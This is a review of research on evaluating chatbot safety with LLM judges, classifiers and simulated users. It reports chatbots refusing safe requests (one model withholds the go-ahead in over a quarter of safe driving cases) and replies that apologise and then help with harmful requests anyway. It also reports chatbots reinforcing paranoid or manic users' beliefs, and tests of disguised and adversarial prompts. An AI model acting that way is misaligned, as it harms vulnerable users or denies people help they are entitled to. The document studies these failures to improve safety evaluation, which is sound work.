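*Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues, 2021) describes the tenth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC), part of a series of research competitions. One task was to build a chatbot that could recognise a toxic comment and answer it politely, but nobody entered it.

The organisers had seven people in the US, Europe and Asia label 1,290 answers to toxic comments as suitable, usable in some settings or unsuitable. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was only 0.1. The organisers attributed this to cultural differences, such as how offensive people found particular swear words. However, their guidelines had no examples, and one category combined bad grammar, excessive length and unsuitable content, so unclear instructions may also have lowered agreement.

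With no entries to judge, the organisers compared three existing chatbots on 160 toxic comments. Raters picked the better of two answers and separately flagged any answer that was toxic or encouraged bad behaviour:

| Chatbot | Comparisons won | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 2.0 | 44.3% | 9.9% |
| GPT-3 | 27.3% | 14.9% |
| Fine-tuned DialoGPT | 17.9% | 13.8% |

BlenderBot was best on both measures, but people preferred GPT-3 to DialoGPT even though they flagged GPT-3 slightly more often. A ranking by preference therefore can't replace a ranking by safety. Four automatic metrics that compared each answer with a human-written one barely distinguished the chatbots. On BERTScore, for instance, all three scored between 0.831 and 0.836. Similarity to one good answer is a poor guide to safety because there are many safe ways to reply to an insult.

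By 2025, the organisers of the twelfth edition had reduced the safety task to classification. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how teams were asked to mark replies as safe or unsafe under an early MLCommons policy covering seven hazards, including violent crime, self-harm and hate. Teams could use only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, to encourage methods that didn't rely on large commercial ones. For training they had three English datasets of labelled dialogue, with translations into seven other languages.

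The multilingual test combined 325 dialogues labelled for antisocial content with 227 conversations in which a harmful request referred back to earlier turns, all available in eight languages. GPT-4o-mini made translation errors that changed whether a reply was safe, and so whether its label was correct. The organisers therefore translated the test again with GPT-4o. A separate cultural test had 437 answers to questions involving the customs and laws of 50 countries.

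The measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen unsafe reply a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. A perfect classifier has 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Unlike F1, it doesn't depend on where the developer sets the cutoff. The baseline was a small version of Llama Guard, and only two teams took part:

| Entry | Multilingual | Cultural |
|---|---|---|
| Team 3 | 0.965 | 0.483 |
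| Team 2 | 0.852 | 0.483 |
| Llama Guard baseline | 0.810 | 0.513 |

Team 3 appears to have trained existing language models on the competition's data, while Team 2 wrote instructions for one. Team 3's entry was clearly better on the multilingual test, but no entry did better than guessing on the cultural test. If about half of the 437 answers were unsafe, a classifier that guessed would usually have a ROC-AUC between 0.45 and 0.55, and all three entries scored within that range. Mendonça and colleagues suggest that Team 3's training may have made its model forget cultural knowledge that the baseline retained, but the results don't show that the baseline had any.

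GPT-4 or GPT-4o proposed the labels and one graduate student checked them, including those about the customs of 50 countries, so a high score means agreement with a language model whose work one person had reviewed. The task didn't rank chatbots, so it didn't show whether a classifier with a ROC-AUC of 0.965 would put them in the right order. In the competition's other task, on the quality of conversation, every automatic metric ranked a Mistral chatbot much higher than people did, so averaging several metrics wouldn't have corrected the error.

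### Why LLM judges took over scoring

GPT-4o's role in the 2025 competition reflected a wider change. Researchers were using large language models to create the labels for testing smaller classifiers, and letting the large model score the chatbots directly was simpler. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) call LLM judges the default way of scoring safety benchmarks and describe them as flexible and sensitive to context, but expensive to run at scale.

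Flexibility matters because safety policies change, and a classifier with fixed categories usually needs more training each time. A current judge can also read a whole conversation and a description of the user, whereas the DiaSafety classifiers accepted at most 128 tokens, roughly 100 English words, for the message and reply together. However, CASE-Bench found that judges may not weigh this context as people do. A judge can also point to the turns that justify its verdict, which makes errors easier to check.

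In their work on AI companions, Liao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge ten chatbots in simulated conversations, after finding that its verdicts agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.95. They then trained a classifier called CompanionGuard on the failures it found. For each failed conversation, one training example ended with the first unsafe reply, and another, labelled safe, ended one reply earlier, so that the classifier could learn to recognise the point at which a conversation went wrong. Its average F1 was 68.3%, about 31 points higher than that of gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, a general-purpose safety model given the same policy.

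CompanionGuard is a guardrail, a filter that checks replies while people are using a chatbot. Trained classifiers remain most useful as guardrails. A guardrail may have to check every reply before the user sees it, so speed and cost matter more than in a test that runs once for each new model.

Some benchmarks still use classifiers for scoring. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests chatbots that look up documents before answering, counts a reply as unsafe if at least two of Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard flag it. This method is inexpensive and easy to repeat, and the vote removes mistakes that only one classifier makes. But *Who Judges the Judges?* warns that specialised safety models may misjudge a reply that refuses a request and then helps with it anyway. The vote will not correct that mistake if two of the three classifiers make it.

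The distinction between classifiers and judges has also become less clear. *CourtGuard* (2026) distinguishes between classifiers with fixed training, models that follow a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, and general-purpose models instructed to judge. All three can be built from the same large language models. According to Alloula and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 is a cut-down version of Meta's Llama 4 Scout with further safety training, and gpt-oss-safeguard is an OpenAI reasoning model with extra training in applying policies.

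Jeon and colleagues tried to return to small, fast classifiers by training them on the majority vote of seven automatic raters, a mixture of LLM judges and versions of Llama Guard. Agreement among the raters was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23 on about 563,000 replies. Removing replies with close votes raised kappa to about 0.8 but discarded 45% of the data, including many of the difficult cases where accuracy matters most.

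A more basic problem with their final test is that its labels describe whether the original request was harmful, not whether the chatbot's reply was. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb, the correct verdict on its reply is "safe", but the test would count this as an error. A classifier could get a perfect result by judging only the requests, but it would then give every chatbot the same safety score.

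## Controlled tests of language models used as safety judges

A safety judge can agree with people for the wrong reason. If most of the safe replies in a labelled test set begin with "I'm sorry", a judge that only looks for apologies will match the human labels well, but it will fail on a chatbot that apologises and answers the dangerous question anyway. In controlled tests, researchers look for such faults by changing one thing at a time. They edit a reply in a way that should not affect its safety, or take replies from a different chatbot, and check whether the judge's verdicts or error rates change.

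### Apologies and order

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 LLM judges on 2,303 pairs of replies to prompts on topics such as self-harm, toxicity and misinformation. Each judge chose the safer reply or called a tie. Trained annotators had already compared the same pairs, with three people judging each pair in one half of the data and two specialists judging each pair in the other half, which concerned child sexual abuse.

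In the first test, the researchers paired each reply with a copy of itself that had one superficial addition. Some copies began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond, then gave the original answer in full. A good judge should call a tie, but nine of the 11 judges strongly preferred the copy with the apology. For GPT-4 Turbo, that copy's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 97 percentage points.

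The second test, which was closer to real use, compared replies from two different chatbots. Adding the apology to all of one chatbot's replies raised its win rate by up to 15 points. This effect was smaller than in the first test because real replies usually differ in more important ways. Swapping the order of the two replies had a larger effect, up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku, which favoured the second reply. Fake citations lowered win rates by up to 8 points, and longer wording made almost no difference.

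Order effects are easy to avoid by scoring replies one at a time or by showing the judge each pair in both orders. Apologies are harder to deal with because some chatbots apologise more than others. If the effect is proportional, a chatbot that apologises in an extra 20% of its replies would gain about 3 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, which may be more than the real difference between two models.

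Agreement with people did not predict which judges would resist these effects:

| Judge | Agreement with people | Change in win rate from an apology | Change in win rate from order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | 6 points | 18 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70% | 4 points | 16 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 12 points | 23 points |
| Mistral Large | 68% | 1 point | 12 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | 5 points | 1 point |
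| Command R Plus | 62% | 1 point | 13 points |

The agreement figures may slightly understate how well the judges perform, because the judges were told to call a tie when two replies were equally safe, whereas the annotators could pick the better-written one. Still, no judge reached 60% agreement on self-harm.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also reran each judge on the same input, with the randomness setting at zero. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts. These changes mostly cancelled out, and no judge's overall win rates moved by more than 0.6 points.

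### The style of a reply

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four safety classifiers built from language models. They took 100 replies, half of them unsafe, and had another model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. New human labels matched the original ones at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting barely changed how harmful the replies seemed to people.

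Rewriting replies as stories caused the most trouble. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used set of 400 harmful requests, missed 12% of the unsafe replies in their original form and 36% when they were stories. The share missed by ShieldGemma rose from 50% to 70%, and the share missed by WildGuard from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 did not miss more unsafe replies, but it raised more false alarms. There were only 50 unsafe replies, so WildGuard's increase amounts to five replies and could be partly chance, while the HarmBench classifier's increase amounts to 12.

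A fault like this can give two equally safe chatbots very different scores. The HarmBench classifier also flagged 14% of safe replies written as stories, compared with 22% of those in the original style. If two chatbots each gave unsafe replies 10% of the time, the classifier would flag 28.6% of replies from the one using the original style and 19% from the one telling stories.

LLM judges can also change their verdicts when only the wording changes. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges rate replies in six languages, including 300 replies on subjects such as financial advice. On those 300, Claude Haiku 4.5's safety verdicts matched across languages only 80% of the time. Command A's matched 98.7% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.09, because it gave nearly every reply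 the same verdict and the few exceptions were rarely consistent across languages. Some of the inconsistency may come from Google Translate, which produced the translations.

The judges also differed in what they rated as safe advice. Haiku rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot should not give advice in regulated fields at all. GPT-4o mini, which had written the replies, gave every reply the same safety verdict in every language. The study had no human labels, so it cannot show which judge's ratings were closer to people's.

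### Replies unlike those in the validation set

Developers usually validate a judge on one collection of replies and then use it on another. Researchers call a difference between the two collections "distribution shift". Every new chatbot introduces some shift, because its replies did not exist when the developer validated the judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four automatic judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, against 6,642 human labels. The judges rated replies from four open models to 100 HarmBench requests. In many cases, the models were under adversarial attacks meant to make them answer what they would normally refuse. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would give 50%, the paper gives both 53% and 57% as the judges' average accuracy. For requests without adversarial changes, the HarmBench classifier was right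 on 45% of replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 27B.

The researchers labelled only replies that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because most of the rest were refusals and labelling them would have used up the budget. StrongREJECT had therefore wrongly flagged every harmless reply in the data, so these results do not mean that judges are useless in ordinary testing.

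An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 replies, 500 of them unsafe. A first judge flags 400 of the unsafe replies and 950 safe ones. A second judge also catches 400 unsafe replies and wrongly flags 950 safe ones, and its verdicts overlap with the first judge's as follows:

| | Replies | Flagged by second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, flagged by first judge | 400 | 340 |
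| Unsafe, passed by first judge | 100 | 60 |
| Safe, flagged by first judge | 950 | 570 |
| Safe, passed by first judge | 8,550 | 380 |

The second judge is right on 89.5% of all replies. Among the replies that the first judge flagged, it catches 85% of the unsafe ones but passes only 40% of the safe ones, so its accuracy would be 62.5% on a sample with equal numbers of each. Harmful replies that StrongREJECT passed never reached a human rater, so the results leave out the harm it missed. All four judges in the study date from 2024.

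The paper's label counts contain errors. It gives the total as 6,442 in one place, but the 2,370 labels from the researchers and 4,272 from paid workers add up to 6,642. It also says the 1,437 harmful replies are 78% of the total, but they are 22%. The two percentages appear to be swapped, since the paper also reports that the lowest harm ratings were the most common. If so, people judged fewer than a quarter of these flagged replies harmful.

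The Chinese study *Who Judges the Judges?* avoids this selection problem by keeping replies whether or not a judge had flagged them. Four chatbots answered 538 plainly worded prompts and 8,877 disguised versions of them, and seven safety classifiers rated the replies. On the disguised prompts they performed as follows:

| Classifier | Unsafe replies caught | Safe replies flagged | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
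| YuFeng-XGuard | 64% | 12% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3Guard (counting "disputed" as unsafe) | 60% | 15% | 0.45 |
| MD-Judge | 47% | 8% | 0.39 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43% | 8% | 0.35 |
| NeMo Guard | 26% | 6% | 0.20 |
| WildGuard | 23% | 3% | 0.20 |
| PolyGuard | 43% | 69% | −0.25 |

PolyGuard flagged safe replies more often than unsafe ones. If its error rates were the same for every chatbot, it would rank the chatbots in reverse order of safety. Classifiers disagreed with the reference labels more often on disguised prompts than on plain ones in 45 of the 49 combinations of classifier and topic. For two of the disguises, every classifier missed more than 70% of the unsafe replies.

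The chatbots' safety ranking also depended on the type of prompt, even by the reference labels. On plain prompts, DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least safe, with 3.4% of its replies unsafe compared with 1.9% for Kimi-K2.5. On disguised prompts, Kimi-K2.5 was the least safe, with 30.1% unsafe compared with 24.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Three language models proposed the reference labels, a fourth settled disagreements, and safety experts checked samples. The labels also follow a company's internal policy, which the classifiers did not see. In one case, a user asked for a translation of a French sentence calling smoking one of life's pleasures, and an accurate translation counted as unsafe under the policy. Many people would disagree, so some of the harm the classifiers "missed" reflects a different standard.

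### Long and supplied context

A judge needs context to recognise content that is unsafe only in context, but extra text can also make it miss unsafe content. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, placed short safe and unsafe passages inside harmless text from Wikipedia and tested 15 configurations of safety classifiers. As the total length grew from about 250 words to 32,000, the share of unsafe passages that the classifiers caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points, while their verdicts on safe passages changed little.

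Much of the loss in detection occurred by 1,000 words, which is within the length of a detailed chatbot reply. Llama Guard 3 caught 66% of unsafe passages at 250 words but only 38% at 1,000. A chatbot that surrounds harmful advice with harmless explanation could therefore look safer than one that gives the same advice briefly. The newer gpt-oss-safeguard-20B declined much less, from 84% at 250 words to 69% at 32,000.

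When the researchers filled the space with copies of the unsafe passage instead of Wikipedia text, detection fell by only 18 points. Dilution therefore matters more than length. Judging the text in separate pieces recovered some of the lost accuracy, but this would not work when the harm comes from several turns combined.

Chatbots that look up documents before answering create a similar problem. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) showed five judges the same replies with and without harmless retrieved documents. The documents changed 8.4% of the verdicts, and a single document had almost as much effect as ten. The researchers labelled 150 of the changed verdicts and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong. If that sample is typical, the documents made about 5.4% of all verdicts wrong and corrected 3%, a net loss of 2.4 points in accuracy. The effect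 depended on which model wrote the reply, so it could alter a ranking of models.

Some context, such as the safety policy a judge is given, should change its verdict, but Alloula and colleagues found that judges often stick to what they learned in training. They gave altered safety policies to 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One of these policies classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. On a multilingual set of prompts, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of verdicts, but they changed only about 5%. Removing the policy barely affected accuracy on the original task, which suggests that the judges had hardly been using it.

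The judges could follow instructions. Most correctly applied an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. The judges also followed the altered safety policies more than twice as well when the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with categories 1 and 2. These tests mainly covered users' requests rather than chatbots' replies, but the method is useful for both. A developer can change one rule in a policy and count how many of the verdicts that should change actually do.

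### Judges built on newer models

Newer models have overcome some of these weaknesses. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges, including several frontier models from early 2026, and found almost no preference for longer answers. The order of the replies still affected some judges. Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly neutral, but GPT-5.4 chose the reply in one position about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Order strongly biased two smaller judges, even though they gave almost identical verdicts when run again. The test covered general answer quality, so order effects on safety verdicts could be larger or smaller.

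A judge's verdicts depend heavily on how its instructions are worded. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected replies to the 400 HarmBench requests from six chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the replies under 12 sets of instructions that all defined harm the same way. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the 12 sets.

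The ranking was steadier than the rates. Kendall's tau between the rankings from two sets of instructions averaged 0.89, so on average fewer than one of the 15 pairs of chatbots changed order. DeepSeek was always the least safe, but the order of closely matched chatbots was less certain. Under one wording, Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself scored 5.8% and GLM-5 7.9%, while under another they scored 16.8% and 15.0%.

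Most of the instability came from copyright, where the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the test, so they alone could move the overall rate by about 10 points. A clearer rule about when a paraphrase counts as copying might help more than rewording the rest of the instructions. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment shows how much the results differ between wordings but not which wording is best.

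Replacing the judge with a newer model can also change the score. In *MUSE* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 judged the same 190 chatbot turns under the same instructions. GPT-4o labelled 12.1% of the turns as full compliance with a harmful request, while GPT-5.2 labelled 4.7% that way. A developer who switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 between testing two versions of a chatbot could mistake this drop for an improvement in safety.

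Newer judges do not always agree with people more often than older ones. On the 200 human-labelled replies in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Claude Sonnet 5 matched the human verdict 82% of the time, compared with 93% for the much older GPT-4o mini. Both followed instructions that the researchers had been using with GPT-4o mini, which may have given that model an advantage.

Other checks of recent judges are more encouraging. In *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle cultural norms, GPT-5.5 agreed with human labels on 200 replies with a kappa of 0.72, close to the kappa of 0.78 between two people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.86 in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), but against only one annotator and on a sample with extra unsafe replies. None of these 2026 studies repeated the apology test, so they don't show whether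 newer judges still have that bias.

### Juries of judges

A jury combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of replies and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on 10.4%. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong on 20%.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose one jury of three models partly because two of them had opposite order biases. The jury was much less sensitive to superficial changes than most single judges, though apologies and order still affected its judgements. It agreed with people 70% of the time, about as often as its best member. Choosing judges whose biases cancel out requires testing each one beforehand, because adding more models does not guarantee balance.

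The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* shared many of their mistakes. One judge was right on 59% of replies overall but on only 30% of those that the other three had all got wrong. For another judge, the figures were 54% and 17%. On some types of request, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%. This makes the test more reliable, but the resulting score doesn't cover the harder requests.

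In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), a study of chatbots that also handle images, GPT-5 agreed with people at a kappa of 0.68 and with two other companies' models at 0.82 and 0.83. The paper treats the agreement between models as further evidence that the judge is reliable, but the models would also agree if they made the same errors.

A good single judge may also do as well as a jury. *aipsy-judge* (2026) cites a clinician-informed study of safety for people with psychosis, in which the best judge had a kappa of 0.75 and the jury 0.74. A jury is therefore worth its extra cost only if it agrees with human labels more closely than its best member does.

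### What a validation set must contain

The labelled replies from each model in the ranking should include some that the judge passed. Developers can save labels by sampling flagged and passed replies separately. Take model A from the earlier worked example, with 10,000 replies, of which the judge flagged 896. Suppose people label 300 of the flagged replies and find 107 unsafe, then label 600 of the passed replies and find 5 unsafe. The estimated number of unsafe replies is

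(107 / 300) × 896 + (5 / 600) × 9,104 ≈ 395

or about 4%, which is the true rate. The margin of error is about 0.8 points, compared with 1.3 for 900 labels on replies chosen completely at random. The number of missed replies remains uncertain, since 5 out of 600 is compatible with anything from about 25 to 175 in total. But a developer who labelled only flagged replies would have no estimate of it at all.

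The set also needs replies in a range of styles, based on how the models write. If one model often apologises and another uses long lists, the developer can add or remove those features and have people relabel the edited replies. Comparing the judge's error rates across styles then shows whether it favours one model's style.

Pairs that differ only in context test whether a judge takes context into account correctly. The added context should change the verdict in some pairs, such as when it reveals that the user has a peanut allergy, but not in others, such as when it is an irrelevant document. Both kinds are necessary because a judge that ignores context would pass the second kind, and a judge that reacts to any added text could do well on the first. As with CASE-Bench, a pair should count as correct only if the judge gets both versions right.

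Finally, the developer should run the judge several times on the same replies, and again with a few equivalent wordings of its instructions, chosen before anyone sees the ranking. If two models swap ranks between runs or wordings, the developer should report them as tied. Repeated runs reveal only instability, so the developer still needs to check the judge against human labels to find mistakes it makes every time. The developer should repeat the whole validation for each new version of the judge.

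## Simulated conversations scored by a model and checked by people

A judge needs conversations to score, and the ones that matter most are hard to obtain. A list of single prompts can't show what a chatbot does after a user has argued with it for ten messages, and researchers can't ask people in a crisis to supply examples on demand. Many recent tests, including SAFE-Teen and CompanionSafe, therefore have a language model play the user. The method usually works like this:

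1. Researchers write a profile of an imaginary user with a history and an aim, such as someone with mania who has stopped sleeping and wants approval for a risky investment.
2. A language model reads the profile and writes the user's first message. The chatbot sees only the message.
3. The chatbot replies, the simulated user responds to the reply, and the conversation continues up to a fixed number of turns. The simulated user often has instructions to keep pressing until the chatbot makes a mistake.
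4. An LLM judge scores each exchange, the whole conversation, or both.
5. People score a sample of the same material, and the researchers compare their verdicts with the judge's.
6. The researchers average each chatbot's scores over the same set of profiles.

The simulated user adapts to the chatbot's replies, so a chatbot that resists early gets different messages from one that gives in, and no two chatbots take exactly the same test. Scripted messages are the same for every chatbot, but they don't change in response to what the chatbot has just said.

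### A clinical audit of nine chatbots

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, applied the method to users with psychiatric problems. Their audit, SIM-VAIL, has five kinds of vulnerability: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment. Each kind of user comes with one of six aims:

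- getting a false belief confirmed
- getting reassurance that makes it easier to avoid something
- becoming emotionally dependent on the chatbot
- playing down symptoms
- getting permission for a risky action
- glorifying an extreme mental state

This makes 30 users. Each talked three times to each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations of up to ten turns. The chatbots were two versions each of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and one of Llama, all now more than a year old. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. Claude Opus 4.5 read each whole conversation and scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

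Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the safest chatbot, with an average score of 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Grok 4 was the least safe. Scores tended to get worse as conversations went on, often because the chatbot kept doing something that would help most people. For example, validation that can comfort a lonely user can also strengthen a paranoid user's suspicions.

The differences between chatbots depended on the user's condition. The Grok models behaved much like the others with OCD users but far worse with manic users, so a test that included only OCD users would have missed most of this difference.

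### What the clinicians' ratings prove

To check the judge, 27 doctors rated 375 exchanges, each made up of one user message and the chatbot's reply. Some exchanges had two or three raters, for a total of 488 ratings. The doctors did not know which chatbot had replied, the user's profile or the judge's score. The judge's scores correlated with the doctors' ratings at 0.49, while two doctors' ratings of the same exchange correlated at 0.41. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge was at least as reliable as an independent clinician.

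This is a low standard, because the intraclass correlation between doctors was 0.31, meaning that less than a third of the variation in their ratings came from real differences between exchanges. By the standard formula, a reliability of 0.8 would require averaging the ratings of about nine doctors, and no exchange had more than three.

When raters are this noisy, a judge can agree with them more than they agree with each other and still get a lot wrong. If two doctors' ratings have a correlation of 0.41, one doctor's ratings should have a correlation of about 0.64 (the square root of 0.41) with the average of a very large panel. A judge that perfectly reproduced the panel's average would therefore have a correlation of about 0.64 with a single doctor, above the 0.49 observed. Dividing 0.49 by 0.64 gives an estimate of about 0.77 for the judge's correlation with the panel's average. That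 is higher than one doctor's 0.64, but it leaves about 40% of the variation in the panel's average unexplained. If the judge's errors are larger for some chatbots than for others, they could change the ranking.

Even the judge's lead over the doctors is uncertain. The figure of 0.41 comes from only 104 exchanges, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.24 to 0.56. The researchers also chose similar numbers of exchanges at each of the judge's ten score levels. This spreads out the judge's scores, which tends to raise the judge's correlation with people more than people's correlation with one another.

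The doctors also rated each exchange without seeing the earlier turns, so they could not recognise harm that depended on that context. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge they were checking, had the same limit. But the chatbots' overall scores came from Opus 4.5, which read whole conversations. Only Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist, checked those scores, by independently rating 270 conversations. The intraclass correlation with Opus was 0.73, which is encouraging, but Weilnhammer was the only rater and also helped to design the test.

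The study reports no human ranking of the nine chatbots. Weilnhammer's ratings could produce one, since they cover one conversation between each user and each chatbot, or 30 per chatbot. The main check on the ranking was a second LLM judge, GPT-5.2, whose overall risk scores correlated at 0.91 with Opus's. Two models can make the same mistakes, so this is weaker evidence than agreement with people. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 is probably too large to be a judging error, but the order of chatbots with similar scores is less certain.

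### ImpactBench and the effect of weighting

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested a much wider range of behaviour. They drew 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks. Each metric describes one good or bad behaviour, such as encouraging users to reflect or calling them by pet names, and has three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. That makes 4,854 conversations for each of ten models, or 48,540 in total.

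Claude Sonnet 5 played the users for up to six turns. To make the test more uniform, the researchers planned some of the users' moves in advance, such as mentioning an urgent deadline in the third message. Repeated conversations differed on 6.1% of the planned objectives with these moves and on 18.9% without them.

The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, decided whether each behaviour was present. The models showed the good behaviours in 68.7% of conversations and avoided the bad ones in 53.1%. The second figure is closer to a safety score, and the ranking it produces depends partly on how the benchmarks are weighted:

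| Model | Harm avoided, all conversations weighted equally | Harm avoided, all benchmarks weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% (5th) | 55.9% (5th) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 50.5% (6th) | 47.1% (7th) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 49.9% (7th) | 48.0% (6th) |
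| GLM-5.2 | 39.5% (8th) | 34.2% (8th) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.7% (9th) | 32.6% (9th) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.8% (10th) | 25.8% (10th) |

Two large benchmarks supply more than half of the harm score if every conversation has the same weight. Giving every benchmark the same weight instead makes one with a single harm metric count as much as another with 109. Neither choice is obviously right. Switching from the first weighting to the second changes the order of only four of the 45 pairs of models (Kendall's tau = 0.82), and the two models in each of those pairs were within three points of each other under the first weighting. The weighting therefore matters for choosing between Luna and Sonnet, but not between either of them and DeepSeek.

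In another version of the paper, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that model rankings also shifted with the user's age. Each model mostly did well on the same benchmarks with teenagers as with adults, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96, but these correlations don't show which models changed places in the rankings or by how much. On average, models avoided harm more often with teenagers, by 2.7 percentage points.

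Nineteen outside experts reviewed conversations for only 18 of the 809 metrics, and the judge agreed with the expert majority in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667. Only four metrics had several reviewers for each conversation, with nine conversations per metric, so the 83.3% apparently means 30 matches out of 36, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 92%. On those four metrics, two experts gave the same verdict 44% to 73% of the time.

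Some of the unchecked metrics may not work. On one benchmark about intruding on users' planning, every model failed every harm metric in every conversation. The researchers say they need to audit the metrics and the judge before attributing the failures to the models. A metric that every model always fails doesn't affect the ranking, but it makes all the models look less safe.

Experts also disagree about what should count as harm. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against online extremism, met this problem with Elevate, a test of whether chatbots encourage radicalisation. In Jankowicz (2026), *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, the foundation's Mackenzie Rice describes testing 11 chatbots with users who were looking for extremist information or airing grievances. Reviewers disagreed about where venting becomes dangerous, so a chatbot failed a conversation if most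 judges gave it a fail. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, by Windeler and Rice, is an earlier account, apparently of the same test. It describes a plan to compare AI verdicts with human ones and treat the experts' verdicts as the standard. They wrote it before the results were available, so it gives no figures for agreement.

### DailySafe and the need for blind labels

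*DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots with scripted users who had ordinary aims. Its 195 cases have three or four user messages each, usually with photographs. In one, the user cuts raw chicken on a board and later wants to prepare tomatoes on it. The board now looks empty, but the user has not said it is clean. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, had a note explaining each hazard. It was instructed to assess each reply on what the chatbot could know at that point, so a chatbot did not fail for missing a fact the user revealed later.

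The researchers also made two versions of 60 cases by changing one earlier fact. For instance, a driver asks about entering a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance, and the vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres high. Four models gave these results:

| Model | Advised going ahead when there was a risk | Advised going ahead when there was no risk |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% |
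| Kimi-K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% |

Opus 5.5 did best in the risky cases, but it failed to give the go-ahead in more than a quarter of the safe ones. Kimi-K3 had the largest gap between the two rates, so it responded most to the change in context.

In the main test of 16 models, people checked a random sample of 300 conversations. Their safety verdicts matched the judge's on 269, or 89.7%. The paper does not report kappa. If the judge and the people each called 57% of the sample safe, the average rate in the full results, kappa would be about 0.79. The sample has only about 19 conversations per model, too few to show whether the judge is stricter with some models than with others.

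The paper doesn't report whether the reviewers saw the judge's verdicts before deciding, how many reviewers there were or how often they agreed with one another. It reports agreement figures from after a manual inspection of the disagreements. If reviewers can change their labels during that inspection, agreement can rise a good deal. Suppose reviewers first agree with the judge on 255 of 300 conversations (85%), then recheck the 45 disagreements and decide that the judge was right in 14. Agreement rises to 269 conversations (89.7%). Some of those changes may be corrections, but nobody has rechecked the 255 agreements, where the judge and the reviewer may have made the same mistake.

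Seeing the verdict first causes a similar problem. An unsure reviewer may accept a verdict that comes with a plausible explanation, and independent opinions are most useful in borderline cases. ImpactBench's results may show this effect. Its ten internal reviewers assessed the judge's verdicts directly, agreeing with 70, disagreeing with six and remaining unsure about 11, so they agreed in 92% of the cases where they took a side. The outside experts, who gave their own verdicts, agreed with the judge in 83%. The two groups reviewed different samples, so the gap may have other causes.

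A blind check avoids both problems. Reviewers should not see the judge's verdict or the chatbot's name, and researchers should save the first labels before anyone discusses them. They can then settle disagreements and report agreement before and after the discussion. SIM-VAIL's check with the 27 doctors was blind in this sense, so its lower agreement figure may be more trustworthy than DailySafe's higher one.

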